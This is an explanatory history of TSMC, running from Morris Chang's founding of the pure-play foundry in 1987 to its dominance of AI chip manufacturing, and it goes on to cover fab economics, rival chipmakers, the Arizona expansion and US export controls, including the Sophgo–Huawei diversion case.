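# Morris Chang, TSMC and the concentration of AI chip manufacturing

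## 1985 to 1991: a chip factory with no chips of its own

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, makes computer chips for other firms and sells none of its own. Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch electronics firm Philips. That year it had a rented factory, old technology and very few customers. It now makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including most of the processors that train and run AI models.

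### Making a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon carrying transistors, which are microscopic switches, and the wires that connect them. Engineers design the circuit on computers and turn the design into a set of patterns, one for each layer of the chip. A factory, or fab, then builds up those layers on a wafer, a thin silicon disc that holds many copies of the chip. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects the pattern onto it, a step called lithography. It then washes off part of the film and etches away or adds material in the uncovered areas. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times. Afterwards, machines cut the wafer into separate chips, and packaging plants test them and mount them in casings with electrical contacts.

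The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It largely decides whether a fab makes money, since a wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Its name is a length, given in micrometres in the 1980s and in nanometres (thousandths of a micrometre) today. The length used to match a real dimension of the transistor. Dick James, in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane*, finds the match fairly reliable down to 0.25 micrometres, which TSMC reached in 1998, and poor after that. A smaller number still means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same area. The newest one or two nodes in volume production are called the leading edge.

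An AI accelerator, a processor built for the calculations behind AI models, is among the hardest chips to make. It needs leading-edge transistors to do the calculations and a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit with very fine wiring between them. The newest processors also depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. By the early 2000s, chip features had become too small for ordinary ultraviolet light to print precisely, as strategy+business' *A new look at the microchip’s midlife crisis* explains, and the Dutch company ASML began work on EUV machines, which no other company makes.

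TSMC's first factory had none of this equipment, but the company held an unusual place in the industry. In the mid-1980s nearly every chip company was an integrated device manufacturer, like Intel or Texas Instruments, which designed chips and made them in its own fabs. A fabless company designs and sells chips but owns no fab; Nvidia is now the best-known example. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs. Integrated manufacturers such as Japan's NEC already did some of this work when they had spare capacity, according to the company history *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*, but a pure-play foundry does nothing else. In a company profile from the late 1990s, TSMC told shareholders that its charter prevented it from designing or making chips under its own brand.

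### From Texas to Hsinchu

Chang grew up in wartime China, moved to the United States at 18 and studied mechanical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He failed the qualifying exam for a doctorate there and took a job in transistors, not knowing, he says, where it would lead. In the *Oral History Interview* that the trade association SEMI recorded in August 2007, he dates his rise to his first months at Texas Instruments in 1958, when he ran a production line for germanium transistors whose yield was practically zero. Using the physics he had taught himself, he kept changing the temperatures, pressures and impurities. After three months the yield jumped to between 25 and 30 percent, and he could not sleep that night.

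Texas Instruments later paid for his doctorate at Stanford and put him in charge of integrated circuits, and then of its whole semiconductor business. There he worked with the Boston Consulting Group on what they called learning-curve pricing. The company cut prices every quarter, even when customers didn't ask for it, and took market share as its costs fell with experience. A transfer to the struggling consumer division went badly, and he resigned in 1983, feeling that he had been "put out to the pasture". He then spent about a year as president of General Instrument in New York, but left because the firm preferred buying and selling businesses to growing them. In 1985 Taiwan's premier offered him the presidency of the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), the state-backed laboratory responsible for bringing new technology to Taiwanese industry. The pay was much lower, but Chang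 says the novelty attracted him.

ITRI had already spent a decade on chips. Ding-Hua Hu, who directed its first chip project, describes the work in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). On 5 March 1976 (Chang remembers the year as 1975), Taiwan signed a contract to license chip technology from RCA, an American electronics company. The project's four-year budget was about $12 million. RCA asked for $7.5 million and settled for about $3 million. Of the last seven candidates, only RCA agreed to train ten chip designers as well as production staff. ITRI sent engineers to RCA's plants and built a demonstration factory at home, where yields soon reached about 80 percent. In 1980 ITRI spun out United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), an integrated manufacturer that sold chips for telephones and musical greeting cards.

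Chang gives Taiwan's political leaders "all the credit" for the licence, but he does not think it put Taiwan in the semiconductor business. RCA's technology was about a generation old when Taiwan bought it. ITRI, a laboratory without real commercial sales, could not keep pace with Intel, and he reckons that by 1987 it had fallen another generation and a half behind.

### The "least evil choice"

Chang arrived in August 1985. Within weeks K.T. Li, a minister without portfolio and the main patron of Taiwan's technology policy, asked him to plan a new semiconductor company. Chang had about four days to prepare the plan and say how much money the company would need.

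Li also faced a problem that Chang leaves out of his account. According to Hu, four companies, including UMC, wanted government help to build or expand fabs, and the National Science Council had a proposal for a fifth. The chip industry was having a terrible year, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs was willing to support only one project.

Chang told SEMI that he had read Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology whose work in the late 1970s showed that chip design could be separated from manufacturing. One could conclude from this that a company could manufacture chips without designing them, though Mead had not called for one. Chang also knew from three decades in the business how good Intel, Texas Instruments and the Japanese firms were, and he saw little hope for a newcomer that competed with them directly. In his assessment, Taiwan had very little strength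 in research and almost none in circuit design, was weak in sales and marketing, and owned almost no patents. Its one possible strength was making wafers, and he called even that potential rather than obvious.

A pure-play foundry suited these unpromising conditions. It needed no chip designs of its own, and selling manufacturing to a limited number of chip companies was simpler than selling chips to everybody. The lack of patents also mattered less, because most patent fights at the time concerned circuits, not manufacturing processes. Chang called the foundry model the "least evil choice".

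The plan had one flaw, which Chang thought might be fatal: "Where's the market?" The obvious customers were the integrated manufacturers, but they would send work out only if they were short of capacity or no longer wanted to make a product. In the first case, they would take the orders back once they had built more capacity. In the second, the product was probably losing money, and the foundry would take over the loss. Fabless companies could have been steady customers, but there were almost none. People in the industry dismissed the plan, which was understandable given the evidence in 1985.

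Chang had a reason to think the market might appear. At Texas Instruments and General Instrument he had seen designers give up on starting their own companies because they could not raise the money for a fab. A foundry would remove that obstacle and so might create its own customers. He doesn't claim to have predicted the rise of the fabless industry, saying "I only hoped for it".

On 10 September he presented the plan to the cabinet. By Hu's account, he proposed either creating a new company, already named TSMC, to manufacture for all the others, or expanding UMC to do the same job. Li favoured the new company. Another official warned that profits from the first fab would not pay for the second, because each new fab costs more than the last. The premier, Yu Kuo-hua, left the choice open, but the meeting settled that the state would concentrate on one company.

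### Raising the money

TSMC started with $220 million in capital, Chang told Nvidia's head in *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (Computer History Museum, 2007). The government supplied 48 percent, Philips 27 percent, and about a dozen Taiwanese investors the rest. Intel and Texas Instruments turned Chang down, according to SemiWiki. Philips knew his record and was willing to let him try, though it was not sure the idea would work.

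The Taiwanese investors were harder to persuade. Chang thinks he convinced two or three of them, and says the government "coerced" the others. Three ministers, including the premier, helped him. The largest investor was told to take 5 percent. Its owner invited Chang to dinner three times, and each time ten of his staff, who knew nothing about semiconductors, questioned Chang about finance and competition. When the owner tried to take only 2 or 3 percent, the premier phoned to ask whether he was not going to support government policy.

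Histories of the company disagree about the total. *TSMC 30 Years Ago Today* (McLellan, 2018) reports that Jim Dykes, TSMC's first chief executive, put authorized capital at $193 million in a January 1988 speech. James says the company started with only $48 million and raised another $29 million and $205 million in 1988, for a total of $282 million. Most of these figures can be reconciled. TSMC lists paid-in capital of NT$1.3775 billion at its founding in February 1987, which is $48 million at 28.7 Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. That is about a quarter of Dykes's figure, so the shareholders probably pledged $193 million and paid a quarter of it at the start. The full pledge would then be NT$5.51 billion, and Chang's $220 million may be the same amount converted at 25 to the dollar, roughly the rate a few years later. James's total is still too high to fit, and perhaps includes money beyond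 the original pledge.

The state's initial share was probably 48 percent. Dykes gave that figure when the company was less than a year old, and Chang, James and SemiWiki agree with him. *A Brief History of TSMC* (Nenni, 2012) gives 21 percent without citing a source. The government later sold shares, so 21 percent may be a later holding mistakenly dated to 1987.

Besides cash, the state provided TSMC's first fab, which the company leased from the economics ministry and ITRI. Robert Tsao, who ran UMC and had no reason to favor TSMC, says in his interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011) that the plant had taken five years and $100 million to build. He says TSMC paid $2 million in rent, apparently per year, and received $7 million back, labeled as research. By his reckoning, TSMC had the factory free for three and a half years.

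### Leftovers

Chang calls the years up to 1990 "touch and go". TSMC opened with processes of around 3 micrometres, and its total capacity for 1987 was 6,615 six-inch wafers. In January 1988 Dykes told investors that the company was running at 2 and 1.5 micrometres, about two generations behind the best integrated manufacturers. Chang puts the gap at two and a half generations. Investors kept asking Dykes who needed all this capacity.

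He answered by citing the company's charter. TSMC "can have no designs or products of our own", he said, and when it polled customers about their concerns, they most often replied that a foundry should be a partner and not a competitor. A designer that sends a chip to an integrated manufacturer gives its plans to a rival, which will put its own products first when the fab is full. TSMC could promise not to compete with its customers or put its own chips ahead of theirs, and a small firm whose only product depended on someone else's fab had good reason to care about that.

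Customers still took time to trust TSMC. Most of the early work came from IBM, Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola, and Chang describes it as leftovers. The work was unstable, as he had expected, but these customers taught TSMC how to control quality. The few fabless companies then in business mostly went to Japanese manufacturers, which had better technology and which they already trusted. TSMC lost money in 1987 and again in 1990.

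Fabless companies multiplied from 1991. Chang estimates that fewer than a hundred existed before then, most of them struggling, and he counted about a thousand by 2007. TSMC did not lose money again in that time, and its sales rose from NT$2.2 billion in 1990 to NT$19.3 billion in 1994, according to James's figures. Chang believes many of these customers would never have started without a foundry to make their chips. That seems right, but the effect took about four years to appear, and a company with less patient shareholders might not have survived the wait.

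### Whose idea was it?

Tsao says the foundry was his idea. He told the Computer History Museum that in 1984 he proposed that Taiwan encourage many small design firms and build a factory to manufacture for them. On Li's advice, he took the plan to Chang, who was then at General Instrument. They had dinner in New York, but nothing came of it. Tsao says he later saw a letter in which Chang told Li that the project was unworkable and that only memory chips had a future in Taiwan. TSMC opened in 1987, using what Tsao regards as his plan.

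Hu, who knew both men and had kept the paperwork, told the Computer History Museum that Chang had indeed read the proposal. But he dates the New York trip to February 1985 and remembers a milder letter, in which Chang asked why UMC was not more ambitious about memory and otherwise raised no objection. Hu also says Tsao wanted UMC to invest in design companies and manufacture for those, an arrangement he compares to a membership club, whereas Chang's foundry would take anyone's work.

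Tsao admits a further difficulty with UMC, which sold its own chips and could not reasonably expect competitors to become its clients. He says this is why he suggested a separate company for manufacturing. Officials came to a similar view, according to the Taiwanese outlet Business Next. They thought it would be easier to build a foundry from nothing than to convert an integrated manufacturer, and they did not want UMC to become a state-backed monopoly.

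Hu argues that neither man invented the foundry. An ITRI newsletter of October 1978 described Taiwanese firms designing chips and paying the institute to make them. In 1979 Mead lectured on a fab that would serve many small design firms, and compared it to a printing press that prints other people's books. An American consultancy was using the term "silicon foundry" by 1980, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, endorsed the concept at its forum. Chang told Huang that he had done foundry work in the late 1950s, when Texas Instruments produced a transistor that IBM had designed.

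So Chang did not originate the idea. He may also owe something to Tsao, whose proposal he had seen months before he wrote his own plan. In the SEMI interview he credits Mead and never mentions Tsao. He can claim to have founded the first large company that did only foundry work and did it for any customer, at a time when most of the industry thought this was not a viable business.

### How much was the state's doing?

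Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, gives the government a leading role in *Chip War* (2022), a history of the chip industry. In his account, the state put up 48 percent of the money on the condition that Chang find a foreign chip firm to supply advanced technology. It then pressed wealthy families to provide most of the rest. Miller also tells the story of the reluctant businessman, whom the premier reminded how good the government had been to him for twenty years.

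Chang and Miller appeared together in Taipei in March 2023, Taiwan News reported. According to live notes by Staś Butler, apparently from that event, Chang said he wished he had written Miller's book himself, but that it overstates the government's role. According to the same notes, the state began selling its 48 percent stake in 1994.

The sale is weak evidence about 1987. Chang's 2007 recollections support Miller's account of the founding, including the telephone call. Roughly 70 percent of the capital came from the government or from investors it had coerced. The state also supplied the first factory and much of the trained staff. In ChinaTalk's *How Taiwan Sees the Chip War*, Lin Hong-wen, a Taiwanese journalist who has written about the company, names talent, capital and technology as the decisive factors and traces some of the talent to the RCA training. It is very hard to see how TSMC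 could have opened on private money alone.

Chang has a better case on what the company became. Li asked for a semiconductor company, not a foundry, and the other firms asking for state support had more conventional plans. The government expected TSMC to serve Taiwan's own chip designers, but Tsao complains that its first chief executive preferred large customers overseas, which suggests that the managers were not simply carrying out official wishes. Miller would probably accept much of this, since he described Chang to the Carnegie Council as an underestimated entrepreneur. The state's role and Chang's also overlap, because he was president of ITRI, a state-backed institute, when he wrote the plan. He stayed there as president and then chairman until 1994, while also chairing TSMC.

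## 1991 to 2026: how leading-edge production came to rest with one firm

By Chang's estimate, TSMC grew more than 50 percent a year on average through the 1990s, and its revenue passed $1 billion in 1995. IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Toshiba and UMC competed with it in that decade, also making chips to other companies' designs. Shang-Yi Chiang, a Hewlett-Packard engineer, at first turned down an offer to run TSMC's research and development because the company seemed small and unstable. He joined in 1997, after working out that the signing bonus was worth more than his salary until retirement. His recollections in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) explain much of what followed, and he attributes a good share of it to luck.

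### Why size pays

Chiang says a production line for 16-nanometre chips needs about 300 machines, some of which process 300 wafers an hour and others only three. A company that buys one of each gets three wafers an hour, and most of its equipment stands idle. A second slow machine doubles the output for little extra money. The cost per wafer falls steeply until the fab reaches 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month, and Chiang thinks a leading-edge fab needs at least 30,000 to compete. TSMC and Samsung also pay 15 to 20 percent less than small buyers for the same machines.

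The cost of making a chip depends heavily on how many wafers a fab processes. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, at $4 billion a year. If the fab processes 600,000 wafers a year, each wafer carries about $6,700 of the cost. At 240,000 wafers, each carries about $16,700. Suppose also that every wafer holds 100 chips, of which 80 work at the higher volume but only 50 at the lower. The fab then costs about $83 per working chip in the first case and $333 in the second, excluding silicon, power and staff.

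A busier fab is likely to have a better yield, because each wafer gives engineers more evidence of what is going wrong. This is part of the learning curve that Chang had used to set prices at Texas Instruments. Chiang applied the same idea to research. Developing a new process took about six rounds of simulating, making test wafers and measuring the results. His engineers worked three shifts so that work on the wafers continued at night, and TSMC finished a generation in a year or 18 months while its American customers took two years. Chiang attributes this speed to employees who would sacrifice their private lives for financial security, and says younger employees no longer do.

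Research costs the same no matter how many wafers a company later sells. In 2022, Chiang estimated that leading-edge development took a budget of at least $2 billion, and that a company needed revenue of about $40 billion to support it. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were that large, and the fourth-largest company had revenue of less than $10 billion. His ratio may be too strict, because TSMC's own rule of spending 8 percent of revenue on research would make $25 billion enough, but the fourth-largest company would still fall far short of that.

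Economies of scale therefore explain why so few companies remain at the leading edge, but not why TSMC pulled ahead of Samsung and Intel, which could both afford to stay.

### Pooled capacity

In the mid-1990s, some of TSMC's competitors raised money for new fabs by sharing ownership with their customers. A customer might pay for 15 or 20 percent of a fab and receive the same share of its output. Chang told Huang at the Computer History Museum that this arrangement was bad for both sides, using Nvidia as his example.

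Nvidia had about 100 employees and $27 million in annual revenue, and was close to bankruptcy, when Jensen Huang and Morris Chang met in 1997. Chang recalls in Acquired's *TSMC Founder Morris Chang* (2025), a podcast interview, that Huang had written to him because TSMC's San Jose office had not answered. Nvidia's sales then grew about fivefold in a year. If Nvidia had owned 20 percent of a fab and used its full share, it would suddenly have needed the entire fab, and the other owners would have had no reason to give up their shares.

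TSMC instead kept its capacity in one pool, reinvested its profits in expanding it, and moved wafers from shrinking customers to growing ones. Nvidia became one of its five largest customers within two or three years. According to Caixin Global's *How Morris Chang built TSMC into a chipmaking colossus* (2026), Huang has repeatedly said that Nvidia would not exist without TSMC.

Chang was less consistent about this than he suggests. In 1996 he set up WaferTech, a fab in the American Northwest, as a joint venture whose partners included two customers, Altera and Analog Devices, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*. Pooling also leaves the foundry paying for unused capacity when demand collapses. TSMC partly protected itself by asking customers for deposits, which Chang threatened to confiscate but never did. After the internet bubble burst, he let customers take their wafers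 later.

Pooling also helps much less when all the customers grow at once. Huang joked in 2007 that capacity had held Nvidia back five times, four of them in the previous week. AI has since made the problem widespread. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told the company's annual meeting in June 2026 that demand had outstripped supply, and called the year's growth "insane". TSMC also could not get enough manufacturing equipment, because the equipment makers were short of components.

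### An offer refused

In 1999 IBM invited TSMC to develop the 0.13-micrometre generation jointly. Chang declined, and told Acquired that he did not need to think about it. TSMC would have had to send its engineers to IBM, and he believed it would have lost the ability to develop its own processes. IBM went to UMC, which accepted.

Chipmakers were then replacing aluminium wires with copper, and they needed a new insulator between the wires so that signals could travel faster. IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years, while TSMC had no experience with it. IBM and its partners chose an insulator that they spread over the wafer as a liquid. Chiang had used a similar material in an earlier generation. It had passed every test and then failed in volume production, and his team had worked through Christmas and New Year to replace it. This time he chose an insulator deposited from vapour.

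IBM's material proved unreliable, and TSMC became the first company to ship production wafers with both copper and the new kind of insulator. Chiang calls this "very, very lucky". UMC, which he remembers as a close rival until then, fell behind. His choice of material was lucky, but he could choose differently from IBM only because TSMC had kept its research in-house.

### The bet of 2010

Chang gave up the chief executive's job in 2005 and took it back in 2009. TSMC was struggling with low yields on its 40-nanometre process, and Nvidia, which had suffered most, wanted compensation. The company had also dismissed 600 or 700 employees over poor performance reviews, and some of them protested outside Chang's home. Chang spent much of his first month on the Nvidia dispute, then went for pizza at the house of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He offered Nvidia more than $100 million and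 gave Huang 48 hours to decide, and Huang accepted.

Chang then fixed research spending at 8 percent of revenue, in good years and bad. It had been 6 or 7 percent, and the research director had had to argue for it every year. Chang had faced a similar problem at Texas Instruments, which repeatedly refused to let him raise his research budget from 4.8 to 5.5 percent.

TSMC's capital spending reached nearly $6 billion in 2010, after almost a decade at $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year, according to Acquired's hosts. Chang's engineers had told him that 28 nanometres would be a "sweet spot", and his market forecasters agreed. The independent directors were so worried that they phoned him a week before the board meeting. He could not convince them, and finally told them that he was responsible for running the company and they needed to let him go ahead. Orders for smartphone chips soon filled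 the new fabs, though Chang admits he had not foreseen how large the smartphone market would become.

### Apple

In November 2010 Jeff Williams, a senior Apple executive, came to dinner at Chang's home and asked TSMC to make Apple's chips. He offered a gross margin of 40 percent, below the 45 percent TSMC was already earning. He also wanted a 20-nanometre process, but TSMC had planned to go straight from 28 to 16 and did not have enough engineers to develop 20 and 16 at once. Chang agreed to develop the 20-nanometre process but took only half the volume Apple wanted, which still required TSMC to borrow billions of dollars.

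In February 2011 Williams paused the talks for two months because Intel had approached Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. Chang visited Cook a month later, and Cook told him that Intel "just does not know how to be a foundry". Chang thinks Cook meant that Intel had never had to answer every customer's requests politely, including the irrational ones, as a foundry must. He does not think Cook was referring to Intel designing its own chips. Chang judged his own fab managers by how many complaints their customers made, and did not keep separate profit figures for each fab.

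The detour had delayed TSMC's next generation, the 16-nanometre process. Apple may have preferred a supplier that did not compete with it, but rather than wait, it gave its first orders to Samsung, its main competitor in phones. TSMC was ready about half a year later and won back most of the business.

Chiang thinks packaging tied Apple to TSMC more firmly. In 2009 he had asked Chang for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to work on it. Graphics processors sat far from their memory chips because the wiring on circuit boards was coarse, and he calculated that about 30 percent in speed and 60 percent in power was lost as a result. He solved this by mounting the processor and memory side by side on a piece of silicon with much finer wiring. TSMC called the technology CoWoS.

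At first, the only customer for CoWoS was the chip designer Xilinx, which ordered 50 wafers a month. Nvidia, the customer Chiang had in mind, found it too risky and objected to TSMC's 30 percent margin, when ordinary packaging firms took 5 percent. Chiang became a joke inside TSMC. A Qualcomm executive eventually told him over dinner that he would pay one cent per square millimetre, but CoWoS cost seven. Chiang's team then developed a simpler version, InFO, which met that price and outperformed Samsung's packaging for phone chips. Demand for CoWoS came years later, for use in AI accelerators.

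### Who dropped out

With each generation, fewer companies made the most advanced chips. At 0.13 micrometres, they included IBM, Intel, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments, TSMC and UMC. At 14 and 16 nanometres there were five: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, UMC and GlobalFoundries, which had taken over the fabs of the American chipmaker AMD. China's SMIC joined them later. UMC stopped trying to make smaller transistors, and in August 2018 GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC continued to the newest generations.

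Intel fell behind despite having enough money. Chiang says it could earn the equivalent of $20,000 for a wafer of its own processors, while TSMC charged about $4,000 and had to keep cutting costs. Intel copied each process exactly from the laboratory to the factory and then left it unchanged. This reduced the risk of errors, but TSMC could adopt better machines when they appeared a year later. Intel also took more risks with new transistor designs, which TSMC usually adopted one generation later. Then Intel's 10-nanometre process ran late, and in April 2022 Chang said that Intel still had not caught up.

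The two TSMC veterans disagree about when their company took the lead. Chang remembers being level with Intel in 2011. Chiang says Intel's transistors were better throughout his time at TSMC, which ended in 2013, and that the dimensions of TSMC's 10-nanometre process were closer to those of Intel's 14-nanometre process. He started a project to overtake Intel, and calls its failure one of the biggest regrets of his career. Chiang is probably the better witness, since he ran the research and is describing his own failure. By 2022 even he thought Intel was slightly behind, mainly because of its own mistakes.

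### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is calculated by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100 squared, or 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. A company with 90 percent of the market contributes 8,100, and its rivals together can add at most 100. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for the layers of the AI supply chain.

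| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. The result is nearly nine for model use, 2.4 for memory, and 1.2 for packaging.

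The packaging figure covers CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own technology, so TSMC's share depends partly on which packaging the analysts counted. The figure for model use comes from a single platform that routes requests to different models.

Akimitsu acknowledges that an efficient company can win a large market share without being able to dictate prices, but argues that AI developers have few or no substitutes for these particular steps. TSMC's margins fit both points. They rose from 45 percent in 2010 to the mid-50s by early 2025, which Chang attributes partly to technological leadership. But according to Acquired's hosts, many of TSMC's customers were earning 70 or 80 percent, so TSMC would probably have taken more if it had fully exploited its position.

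Akimitsu gives only Taiwan's share of leading-edge manufacturing, 92 percent. That figure comes from a 2021 study and predates TSMC's production in Arizona, so it is a poor guide to 2026. TSMC was the first company to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips, according to Caixin Global. According to TSMC's *Company Profile*, it served 534 customers in 2025 and had a total capacity of more than 17 million twelve-inch wafers. That capacity is about ten thousand times what it was in 1987, measured by wafer area.

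### Arizona

In 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab near Phoenix, Arizona. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that Chang, who had retired by then, said the chairman decided to build it at the US government's insistence. In the Brookings Institution's podcast *Can semiconductor manufacturing return to the US?* (2022), Chang said America's manufacturing talent had moved into chip design and finance since the 1970s, which he thought was good for the country but bad for making chips there. In a talk reported in MIT's *Morris Chang ’52, SM ’53 describes the secrets of semiconductor success*, he credited Taiwan's success partly to well-trained technicians who rarely change jobs.

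Chang's evidence was WaferTech, which he calls the Oregon plant, although it is just across the state line in Washington. It performed so badly that in 1999 TSMC gave 20 employees three weeks' notice to move there for two years. They fixed many of the problems, but 25 years after the plant's founding its chips still cost about 50 percent more than the same chips from Taiwan. He predicted that American efforts to bring back chipmaking, budgeted at tens of billions of dollars, would be "a very expensive exercise in futility".

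*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips and contributes to TSMC's profits. The fab is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (AppleInsider, 2026). If these chips are about the size of a phone processor, roughly 600 fit on a wafer, and they take up around 1 percent of TSMC's total capacity.

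In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion to $265 billion (Luke James, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, 2026). *TSMC Breaks Ground on Arizona Expansion* (Levytam, 2026) describes another $100 billion pledge at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on 4 December. This was probably the same pledge as July's, since *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (EconoTimes, 2026) still gives the same total. The plans allow for six to more than ten fabs, along with packaging plants and a research center.

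Chang was too pessimistic about how much TSMC would build, but the profits do not show that he was wrong about costs. In remarks quoted by Cadence, a chip-design software supplier, he said that WaferTech was also profitable, but much less so than the fabs in Taiwan. He also expected Arizona to benefit from larger scale and newer technology.

TSMC's newest technology still reaches Arizona years after Taiwan. TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022. It aims to start volume production of them in Arizona in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Until that production starts, Arizona adds nothing to TSMC's leading-edge output.

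### The remaining rivals

Samsung makes leading-edge chips in South Korea and is building a fab in Taylor, Texas. In June 2026, Wei told reporters that TSMC's South Korean competitor had promised to catch up within ten years. He said it had set the same goal 20 years ago and called this "totally a pipe dream". He also dismissed the idea that South Korea could soon copy Taiwan's network of AI suppliers. Wei has an interest in saying so, but the history supports him.

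Intel has been making chips in Arizona since late 2025 with 18A, its competitor to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Intel remains a large TSMC customer, and its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in June 2026 that it would continue to have TSMC make advanced chips for it. Rapidus, a company that the Japanese government set up with local industry in 2022, has made trial 2-nanometre transistors and plans volume production in 2027. Chipmakers seldom publish their yields, so outsiders cannot easily tell how close any of these companies is to matching TSMC.

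Even well-funded new entrants face a long wait. TrendForce reports Wei as saying that a fab takes two or three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. Elon Musk's Terafab project, an attempt to build chip factories on a very large scale, aims to start production around 2029. Samsung has reportedly suggested that Musk's company Tesla use some of the capacity at its Taylor plant instead.

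SMIC, China's largest foundry, has customers and state support but cannot buy EUV machines. It has made 7-nanometre chips with older lithography equipment, which takes more steps per layer and makes good yields harder to achieve. Chiang joined SMIC as an executive in December 2020, and three days later the US government restricted the company's access to equipment for processes of 10 nanometres and below. He left after about a year and calls joining one of the foolish things he has done.

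## 2020 to 2026: how US export controls came to work through the foundry

Chinese chip designers did not need SMIC as long as TSMC would make their chips. An order from a company in Shenzhen to a factory in Hsinchu has no American buyer or seller, and the finished chips do not have to pass through an American port. But since 2020, the US government has claimed authority over more and more of these orders.

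### How American law reaches a Taiwanese factory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology under the foreign direct product rule. According to BIS (2025), the rule can cover a chip that is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or a chip from a plant whose major equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. TSMC's fabs fit the second description because they use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. BIS says that making advanced chips requires American technology, software and tools, so in practice the rule can reach any advanced foundry.

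A chip that falls under the rule may need a licence, depending on its performance, its destination and the companies involved. If it needs one and BIS has not granted it, TSMC must refuse the order.

TSMC has good reason to comply, although its main fabs are outside the United States. US law allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American goods. A foundry on that list could lose its supply of new machines, spare parts and software.

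### Huawei, by name

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone company, designed its own processors and had TSMC make them. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but chips made in Taiwan mostly escaped the restrictions. In May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei-designed chips that foreign fabs made with American equipment. Huawei could still have bought chips designed by someone else, so in August BIS extended the rule again to cover chips that the seller knew were going to Huawei. TSMC took no new Huawei orders after May and stopped shipping in September.

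As long as Huawei ordered under its own name, TSMC could apply this ban fairly easily, because it only had to recognise one large customer and its affiliates.

### Thresholds and warning signs

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to control AI chips by their performance, regardless of who in China was buying them. Its main measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

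The 2022 limit was equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China versions with slower connections. BIS then learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it dropped the connection-speed condition and added a lower TPP limit for chips with high performance for their area.

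A foundry cannot easily apply a limit of this kind. It knows which process it is using, but a chip's performance also depends on its clock speed, memory and packaging. BIS acknowledges that performance is hard to judge from a design file, and that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file.

The 2023 revision therefore gave foundries a list of "red flags". The most concrete was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had to treat such a product as probably controlled, whatever the customer said about its performance, and investigate who would use it and where. If doubts remained, TSMC was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

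BIS also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries needed a licence to send chips to these entities or to anyone acting for them. But TSMC could apply this rule only if it knew who a customer was acting for.

### The Sophgo case

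In October 2024, researchers at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. By then, Huawei had been under a strict export ban for four years.

The House Select Committee on China (2026) described the case in a letter to BIS from its chairman, John Moolenaar. According to the letter, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered the dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Moolenaar calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei, but Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

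According to the letter, which cites SemiAnalysis, TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. These figures are consistent. If a 7-nanometre wafer cost $10,000 and yielded 50 working dies, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, or 2.5 million dies.

In August 2026, nearly two years after the discovery, Moolenaar still described the $1 billion penalty facing TSMC as "potential". That is twice the reported value of the wafers, which is the legal maximum.

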